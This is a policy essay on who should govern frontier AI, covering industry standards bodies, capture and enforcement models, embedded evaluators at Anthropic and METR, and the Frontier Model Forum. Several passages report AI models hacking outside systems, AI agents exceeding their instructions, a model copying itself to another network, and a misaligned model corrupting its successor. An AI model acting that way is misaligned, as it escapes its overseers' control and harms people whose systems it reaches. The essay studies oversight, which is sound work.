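The choice of tests can also favour the companies that founded the body. Abdu and Jacobs observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations seem neutral, although the companies that create AI also play a key part in designing and marketing those evaluations. A developer that helped design a test knows what it measures and can prepare for it, while its rivals may not learn this until the body publishes the standard.

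Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the most detailed charge of capture. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he does not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. He calls the big developers' plan "a cartel by any other name" and compares their request for an antitrust exemption to European car makers' lobbying for an antitrust waiver in 1985. The car makers argued that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request "a ruse".

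Two days after the essay, Gomez said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). He has an interest in the matter, because Cohere, which sells models to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, would have to follow its competitors' rules. That doesn't make him wrong, but a rule that hurts Cohere could still be a good one.

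Founders can avoid much of the harm to small companies by applying a standard only above a certain size or capability, as California's SB 53 does with its heaviest duties. Axios reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all aimed their proposals at the few models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risks. A capability threshold would probably spare most small developers, but it would not spare a small company that had caught up technically, which is the kind of rival the founders have most reason to fear.

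### A body that keeps the law away

Founders can also benefit from an industry body if it makes lawmakers think that they no longer need to act. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance of a law that would cost it $1 billion in delays and compliance. It can pay $100 million towards an industry body that would reassure enough lawmakers to cut the chance to 40%. Its expected loss falls from $600 million to $400 million, so even after paying for the body it is $100 million better off. In general, the body is worth its cost *S* to the company if

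*S* < (*q* − *q*′)*L*

where *L* is the cost of the law, *q* is the chance of the law without the body and *q*′ is the chance with it.

Safety does not appear in this formula. The company will prefer the cheapest body that impresses lawmakers, and its support will depend on how likely a law is. If the chance of a law falls to 5%, the body can save the company at most $50 million, and a company with no other reason to belong would cut its contribution or leave.

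In a 2000 study using American data on toxic chemicals, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that companies reduced their emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater. Critics have long suspected that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme served to keep regulators away. The study also showed that voluntary cuts that forestall a law can, under some conditions, leave everyone better off, because the public gets some protection without the cost of a political fight. This is easier to accept for pollution, where half the reduction may bring roughly half the benefit, than for a model that can break out of its test environment, where half the necessary controls may bring almost no benefit.

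The evidence that AI companies want to avoid regulation is mixed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight for their planned body and went ahead without it after a draft White House order stalled. In July, Amodei asked for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not ask for that unless it was sure the government would refuse.

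An AI company might ask for regulation that suits it. The media scholar Dave Karpf makes this complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic is currently winning the race, that Amodei's proposals all benefit the company, and that it will revise them if they get in its way. He would rather see existing law enforced more aggressively, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's remark that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

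Karpf also writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That no longer fits what Amodei says, since he warns against such trust in his November essay. Karpf's doubts about inspection do not depend on this claim about Amodei.

### Why a body may not see a breach

Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside Anthropic, where they would examine the same models as its staff and write their own reports. Karpf asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and that if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators either to move into industry jobs or to be outmatched by the industry.

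Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He thinks Amodei's scheme is closer to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

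The objection about pay is sound, but it applies equally to government inspectors, who usually earn less than the people they inspect and often later work for them. The Enron comparison does not quite support Karpf's conclusion. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, and Andersen still failed. The law left Enron to choose and pay its auditor. An industry body could do better on this point, even without a law, if it chose each member's evaluators and paid them from a common fund.

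### Why a body may not be able to punish

In the game between two developers, an industry body deters cheating only if *pF*, the chance of catching a breach times the fine, is at least 1. A voluntary body cannot set *F* as high as it likes, because a member can resign instead of paying. The largest penalty it can impose is *V*, the value of membership to that member, so the condition becomes

*pV* ≥ 1

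If membership is worth twice what a company gains from a breach, the body has to catch at least half of all breaches to deter cheating. If membership is worth less than that gain, the body cannot deter cheating even if it catches every breach.

Membership may bring a good reputation, early warnings and sales to customers who insist on a certificate. Some developers may not join because these benefits are worth little when their customers care only about getting the most capable model. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "certainly wants no part of one" and that cutthroat competition seems hard-coded into tech executives.

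### The ratings in *Beyond Training*

Ansari's study offers some systematic evidence of toothlessness. Ansari assesses what twenty mechanisms for governing models in use could each do in four scenarios. A mechanism is a lever if it is central to what those in charge can do, supporting if it adds a layer of defence, irrelevant if those in charge cannot make it useful, and blocked if the scenario itself rules it out.

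| Who governs | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government, through law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments, by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| The industry itself | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Ansari concludes that self-regulation is the weakest of the four approaches. The companies can bind themselves, but they have no authority over a provider that stays out or over someone who modifies an open-weight model. Most of the twelve supporting mechanisms are things the companies already do, and a joint promise to keep doing them sets a minimum only for the signatories.

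The three blocked mechanisms produce technical proof of which model ran and what it did, for example through certificates from secure hardware. That proof needs an independent verifier, which self-regulating companies, as Ansari defines them, do not have. The only mechanism they can use is letting others monitor a model's written reasoning, which a company can allow without being legally compelled. But Anthropic offers three ways of displaying the reasoning and OpenAI provides only summaries, so a common rule would require at least one of them to change its product.

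Cloud platforms and marketplaces have the most ways to enforce their rules, including cutting off customers who break them. They are private too, so private control is not in itself the weakness of industry bodies. An industry body would gain similar strength if the large cloud companies refused to serve developers it had expelled, which would make *V*, in the terms used above, very large.

The poor rating applies only to Ansari's scenario of self-regulation without an independent institution to certify compliance. A consortium with accredited laboratories, independent auditors or a shared system for verifying technical proofs falls outside that scenario and might do better. Even if such a consortium turned all three blocked mechanisms into levers, it would have four levers, one fewer than governments acting by agreement. It might gain a fifth from the reporting of capability evaluations.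 Ansari counts this as a lever only for several governments together, because they can set up a shared evaluation authority, but a consortium with accredited laboratories could arguably set one up too.

The ratings are also one researcher's judgements about models in use, not about decisions to train or release them. A company that cannot control a model after release can still agree with others not to release it. *Beyond Training* is therefore much stronger evidence that a loose set of promises would be toothless than that a consortium with its own inspectors would be.

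### Strict with outsiders, lenient with founders

The charges of capture and toothlessness partly conflict, and a critic who makes both has to explain how a body could have power over rivals but not over its founders. A body can shut out a rival only if being outside it is harmful, and then expulsion would hurt a founder too. If the founders can ignore the body without losing anything, so can Cohere. Hoffman's observation about competitive executives is evidence against a cartel as much as against a strong safety body.

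An industry body can have power and use it unevenly. If three founders each provide 30% of its budget and ten small members provide 1% each, expelling a small member costs the body 1% of its income, but expelling a founder costs it 30% and leaves one of the world's most capable developers outside the rules. The other founders may also hesitate to expel one of their own because they could later need the same leniency.

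To add this to the condition for deterrence, let *r* be the chance that the board punishes a breach it has found. The expected penalty is then *prV*. Suppose that all members have signed the same rules, membership is worth 4 to each of them, and the same inspectors catch half of all breaches. If the board punishes small members nine times in ten, their expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8, and they obey. If it punishes founders one time in five, their expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, and they don't obey.

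An industry body can punish every breach of its standard and still be lenient towards its founders. If the standard requires only what the founders already do, they will never breach it, and the body will have a perfect enforcement record without having changed their behaviour.

In Gomez's main historical example, credit rating, newcomers could not enter the market and paying customers got generous ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It recognised three rating firms and, as Cohere's essay recounts, never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and before the financial crisis the firms gave subprime mortgage securities their highest grade. A government agency had created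 the barrier to entry, so the example is also evidence against the idea that public authority prevents capture.

### What defenders can answer

Defenders of industry bodies can use that last point to argue that it is unfair to compare a real industry body with an ideal regulator. Public officials also depend on companies for technical knowledge, and some hope to work for them later. Lawmakers can also write bad laws without being captured. Clegg, who criticizes self-regulation too, calls the EU AI Act "a dog's dinner" because lawmakers drafted it before ChatGPT existed, then added rules for generative AI without asking whether they needed a different law.

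Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out ideal governance. However, they mean voluntary standards that many kinds of participants develop through an open process. Their argument gives much less support to a body in which three companies write the rules for everyone else.

Defenders can also say that good design prevents capture. Outside directors have no models to sell and no reason to fear retaliation, so they should be more willing to punish a founder, which raises *r*. This works only if the founders cannot dismiss them or refuse to reappoint them. With independent funding, a founder cannot threaten to withhold its 30%. Members could pay several years' fees in advance, in proportion to their revenue, into a fund that none of them controls. The industry would still provide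 the money, but no company would pay its own examiner directly.

Open membership addresses Gomez's complaint about the rating firms if the body publishes its criteria and admits everyone who meets them. But careless developers could join in order to vote for weaker rules. The body could prevent this by having a board set the standards, with no member holding a majority on it.

Ansari also draws a lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators belong to separate institutions. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An industry body could copy part of this separation by giving its investigators their own budget and director, and the right to publish without the board's approval.

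These measures do more against capture than against toothlessness. They make a body more willing to punish its founders, but they do not raise *V*, so a founder can still leave if the punishment is worse than losing membership. The extra strength has to come from customers, cloud companies, insurers or the law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) takes a similar position on the common standards that AI companies offered to the leaders of the G7, the group of large democratic economies. It recommends that governments accept the offer, but join the process themselves, include civil society and make the results enforceable.

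### Signs to look for

Outsiders can check a particular body for both faults. These signs point to capture:

- The founders meet each new standard on the day the body adopts it, without changing anything, while other developers need months or cannot comply at all.
- The body does not publish its criteria for membership, or it admits new members but gives them no say over the rules.
- Members cite the body as a reason to reject a bill, and reduce their contributions once the bill has failed.

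These point to toothlessness:

- Victims, journalists or whistleblowers discover members' serious incidents before the body's inspectors do.
- Inspectors need a member's permission each time they want to see a model or a record.
- A member leaves or is expelled and loses no important customers, suppliers or insurance.

If an industry body has punished several small members but has never delayed a founding member's release, even though founding members have had comparable incidents, it is probably both captured and toothless.

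## The case for leaving each company responsible

When a company releases a harmful model, its victims can sue it, regulators can fine it and its board can dismiss the chief executive. Defenders of company governance argue that people who face these consequences decide more carefully, but only if the decision is really theirs. These defenders would let an industry body advise or warn a developer but not decide for it, because nobody could hold the body accountable for a mistake in the same way.

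### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. For example, one official drafts a policy, another supplies the figures, a committee approves it and a minister signs it. If the policy goes wrong, each can truthfully say that the others contributed too.

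Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. Blaming the whole group either makes the members who objected as guilty as the rest or puts the blame on the organisation and no individual. He preferred to look at what each individual did. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in excusable ignorance or under compulsion, even if others are also responsible.

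He thought members of a group could still be held responsible for its decision if outsiders could trace what each had contributed, so his article is a weaker argument against joint decisions than people sometimes assume. An industry body that published its votes, its evidence and its members' objections would make that tracing much easier than one that issued unanimous statements.

Responsibility can be spread across many people within a company too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September 2026 the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Several people presumably had a part in setting those warnings aside. Still, responsibility is easier to assign in a company than in an industry body. OpenAI's own rules name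 the chief executive, or a delegate, as the person who approves a release, and the law treats the company as a single defendant.

### A joint release that goes wrong

Suppose five developers create an industry body with the power to approve releases. Engineers from the member companies set the pass mark, the body's laboratory tests a member's new model, and its board approves the model by five votes to two. Criminals then use the model to shut down hospitals, causing $10 billion of damage.

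The victims would probably sue the developer first. The developer would reply that it had met the standard and that an independent board had agreed, though two board members would say they had voted against that finding. The testing laboratory would say it had run the tests it was given, and the engineers who set the pass mark would say it had been reasonable at the time.

American courts have sometimes made an industry body pay for a careless standard. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the association, which set standards for blood banks. The association had not recommended an available screening test when William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, and the jury assigned it 30% of the fault. Other courts have decided that a standards body owes no duty to people injured by its members' products, so the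 AI body could not predict its liability.

If a jury gave the safety body the same 30% share, it would owe $3 billion. A body with a yearly budget of $50 million could not pay that. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who cannot pay for the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The member companies could guarantee the body's debts, but sharing the damages would weaken the developer's reasons to be careful.

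For example, an extra month of testing might cost the developer $50 million and cut the chance of the $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. That saves $100 million in expected damage. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident does the extra testing. If the five members share all damages equally, the testing saves the developer only $20 million, and it goes ahead without it. In general, a developer that cares only about money takes a precaution if

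*c* ≤ *s* × Δ*p* × *H*

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *s* is the developer's share of the damages, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *H* is the harm.

The other four members would save $80 million between them if the developer did the testing, so they have good reason to require it. Shared liability can therefore work if the body knows which precautions a member has left out, but otherwise all the members pay for harm caused by the least careful one.

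Liability also has limits when a company decides alone. A developer the size of OpenAI, which Basu reports was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, could pay for a $10 billion accident. But in its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No company could pay for damage on that scale, and in the worst cases there might be no court left to order payment. For these risks, the threat of damages is a poor substitute for somebody with the power to stop the company beforehand.

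A chief executive who approves a disastrous release could lose their job. On a joint board, a rival's representative would return to their own company, and an independent director would lose only a part-time post. But some chief executives are harder to remove than others. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board cannot remove him for long against his will.

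A developer's staff have most of the facts about its model. They trained it, know which tests they left out, and can see how it behaves on their own network. A joint board would know only what they told it and what its own laboratory found in the time available. If a release went wrong, the two could dispute whether the developer had misled the board or the board had failed to ask.

### Six companies promise to police themselves

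Also on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because the president prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document has two pages, one of them for signatures.

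The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
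4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

All four layers belong to a single company or report to it, and none includes anyone from a rival company or a public authority. The external check is also limited. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the outside assessor examines whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an alarm that goes off only after a model has copied itself to another network may work as intended and still be useless. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

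The reported terms include no deadline for setting up the layers and no penalty for leaving one out. They also give no one a new power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, since it must ensure that the company fixes identified problems and could insist on a delay until that happens. But the company can also release the model and fix the problem later. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

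The only promise that required the companies to act together was to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this. The signatories disagree with the White House about how much they have achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the matter as settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg said in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) that it was not meant to be all the companies would ever do.

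The board committees may prove more important than the Accord's vague wording suggests. Directors who have received an auditor's written warning cannot easily plead ignorance, one of the excuses Thompson examined. They may also face lawsuits. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the business. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if they had no such system for dangerous models, or ignored the one they had. These cases are hard to win, however, and they compensate the company for its losses, not the people hurt by its product.

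### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. In September Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants outsiders to publish reasoned conclusions because it cannot publish all the evidence itself. Some of that evidence would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive.

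EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms more fully. The evaluators get company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified.

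Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why visiting testers are not enough. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model might already have done damage inside the company or tried to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model doesn't reveal those. Apollo concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is right, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself.

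METR had challenged Anthropic's risk assessment even before the team moved in. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

The first results of the deeper access came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Embedded evaluation should reveal this kind of disagreement, since a developer has an obvious reason to conclude that it has not yet reached a threshold. But the review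 appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is soon enough to correct the next risk report but far too late to stop a release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

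These cuts are a serious problem for anyone who wants rival developers to decide together. The best evidence of how fast a company is automating its research is also what its competitors would most like to know. If people from those competitors sat on an industry body's board, Anthropic would have good reason to withhold the evidence, and they would have to vote without it. The body could give access only to independent staff, who would pass their conclusions on to the board. But METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. A short summary would hide most of that uncertainty from the people voting.

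*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The essay points out that an accountant with similar personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but evaluators who work on Anthropic's laptops in its offices depend on it for nearly everything they see.

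METR's two unwelcome reviews are reasonable evidence that it can judge independently, but they give it no authority, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. If an industry body chose and paid the evaluators, no developer could dismiss its own evaluator. The body could also make their results comparable. If one team studies Anthropic and another studies OpenAI, each with its own methods, the results won't show which company is safer. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

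### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for acting alone is what he calls the race to the top, in which a developer shows by example that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then push others to follow. In his November essay, he distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competition for staff is one of these forces, and customers and favourable press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that the developer has published, and detailed public reports on risk help others supervise the industry.

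He admits a tension in this theory. The leading company has the most influence over the rest, but by keeping its lead it speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Embedded evaluation is a fair test of the theory because Anthropic started it alone. Altman promised the same access almost immediately. Before the end of September, six companies had agreed in the Accord to use outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI began its pilot in November. No industry body organised any of this, and an industry body would probably have taken much longer.

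But the practice became weaker as it spread. OpenAI's pilot appears to fall short of what Altman had promised, and a company can satisfy the Accord with a yearly visit from an ordinary external auditor. It is also hard to know how much of the change Anthropic's example caused. Sizov reports that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, so the companies would have had good reasons to invite inspectors even if Amodei had said nothing.

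A race to the top rewards a company for what outsiders can see. Job applicants can find out whether a developer has embedded evaluators, but few of them will read the access terms or notice which records the evaluators never received. So a rival can get most of the credit while giving its evaluators less access. An industry body could help by defining "embedded evaluator". If the definition required continuing access to training records, internal monitoring and unreleased models, a company that offered less could not use the label.

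### Two decisions of 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of a company restraining itself, since no rival or regulator forced it to. An industry body could not have improved on that decision. It could, however, have warned other developers about the problem and tested the replacement model with the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, so that the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

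The decision also required the company to give up fairly little. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, only a month after the planned launch. A company that accepts a delay of several weeks may not accept one of a year. Some months earlier, the same company's executives had reportedly set aside safety warnings. Its formal rules can hardly explain both decisions. Its leaders probably became more worried after their models broke into other people's systems.

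Even if every developer were as careful as OpenAI was in September, separate decisions would carry a risk of their own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. Suppose five developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

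1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If five companies, each wrong 10% of the time, decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for the group to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 1%. This improvement requires the five judgements to be independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote makes no difference. A majority can also wrongly block a safe model. But when a release is dangerous and hard to reverse, as with open weights, the calculation is a strong argument against letting each company decide alone.

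The government, not Anthropic, made the other decision, to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June. Anthropic had thought it right to offer these models, but the government overruled it for nineteen days, until they returned on 1 July.

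An industry body might have helped before the order. If independent staff had already tested both models against a common standard, officials would have had test results to consider alongside the company's own assurances. They could also have applied the same standard to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose full launch they delayed soon afterwards. Once the order arrived, the body could have done very little, since its approval would not have protected Anthropic from export controls. If the government had asked the body for advice, OpenAI and Google would have been judging two models whose customers they could hope to win.

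The June case also weakens the argument that whoever decides should bear the consequences. Anthropic lost the business because of the department's decision. Officials answer to courts and Congress, but not the way a company answers to its customers and shareholders.

Defenders of company governance can also point to Anthropic's relations with Washington. The National (2026) wrote in June that the White House had not hesitated to regulate Anthropic, despite its commitment to deregulation, and that the company had refused to remove protections from its technology under pressure. A company that makes its own rules can refuse in this way. If a joint body had set those protections, a majority that preferred to keep the government happy could have voted to remove them for every member.

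### Commitments that bend to rivals

The main objection to company governance is that a developer's promises depend, sometimes explicitly, on what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company respond to a careless rival by choosing to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", as long as it stays "more protective than the other AI developer". This condition measures OpenAI against the careless rival. If safeguards were scored and the rival's score was 3, OpenAI could meet the condition with a 4, even if it had previously required an 8.

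Anthropic's policy has contained a similar idea for years. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might therefore lower its own requirements. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, went further. In it, Anthropic warned that if careful companies paused and others did not, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under its new commitment, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments had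 not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI's clause gives the company permission but is no evidence that it has ever used that permission. Anthropic's rewrite is stronger evidence because the company changed a central promise and cited competition as a reason. Anthropic is also the developer whose leader believes most firmly in the race to the top.

Such clauses have a reasonable defence. If a rival has already made a dangerous capability available to everyone, a company that withholds it loses customers and protects almost nobody. Publishing the exception in advance is also more honest than promising never to make one and then doing so quietly. Anthropic at least requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision that relies on this kind of argument.

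Several companies can each justify weaker safeguards by arguing that they add little to an existing danger, even when their combined effect is large. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can truthfully say that it added only a tenth to the original risk, but together they raised it by half, to 7.5%.

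The problem of many hands can arise even without a joint decision. Thompson discussed officials who excuse an act by saying that someone else would have done it if they had not. He held that they are still responsible because they did it. A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has none makes the same excuse.

A shared pass mark would remove this excuse for members of an industry body, and each chief executive would still approve their company's release and answer for it. But members would face the same temptation again as soon as a careless developer outside the body released its model.

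## What the Frontier Model Forum and voluntary pledges have changed

Leading AI developers have had an industry body since 2023 and have signed several joint pledges, so there is some evidence on whether voluntary arrangements change what companies do. Members' good conduct shows that a body works only if they would have behaved worse without it, which is hard to establish. A company that behaves well after joining may have behaved just as well before, or may have improved because of a new law, an accident or pressure from customers.

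### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still has only these six members. Neither Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer belongs to it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good practice and support standards, to advance safety science, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it has answered five government consultations and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

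Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). At the $400,000 a year that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, the 2025 revenue would cover only seven salaries.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board, and nobody from outside the industry has one. Judging by their job titles, four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. *Our purpose*, the founders' launch statement, promised that an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds would be set up within months. A 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised one, but the current version does not mention it. The Forum does not compel anyone to act, so its founders have little power to abuse, though a board like this would worry anyone who fears capture.

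A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these fairly generously, as models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Membership* also requires an applicant to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside research, have a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and promise at least three years of financial support. These conditions apply to what a company has done before it joins, and they include no later inspection and no penalty for a member whose standards slip.

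### What the members tell one another

The Forum needed twenty months to get from its launch to an agreement on sharing information. In the meantime, its staff alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published new jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) or OpenAI reported on people misusing its models. All the members then signed the agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

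- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or stop it from working as intended. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to steal models or tamper with them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

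Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a flaw may keep it to itself. A member that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, detecting attacks or planning for incidents. The restriction protects the sender's commercial secrets and helps the companies stay within antitrust law.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had successfully shared information under their agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called the first year's results promising and claimed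 "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of improvements or describes one.

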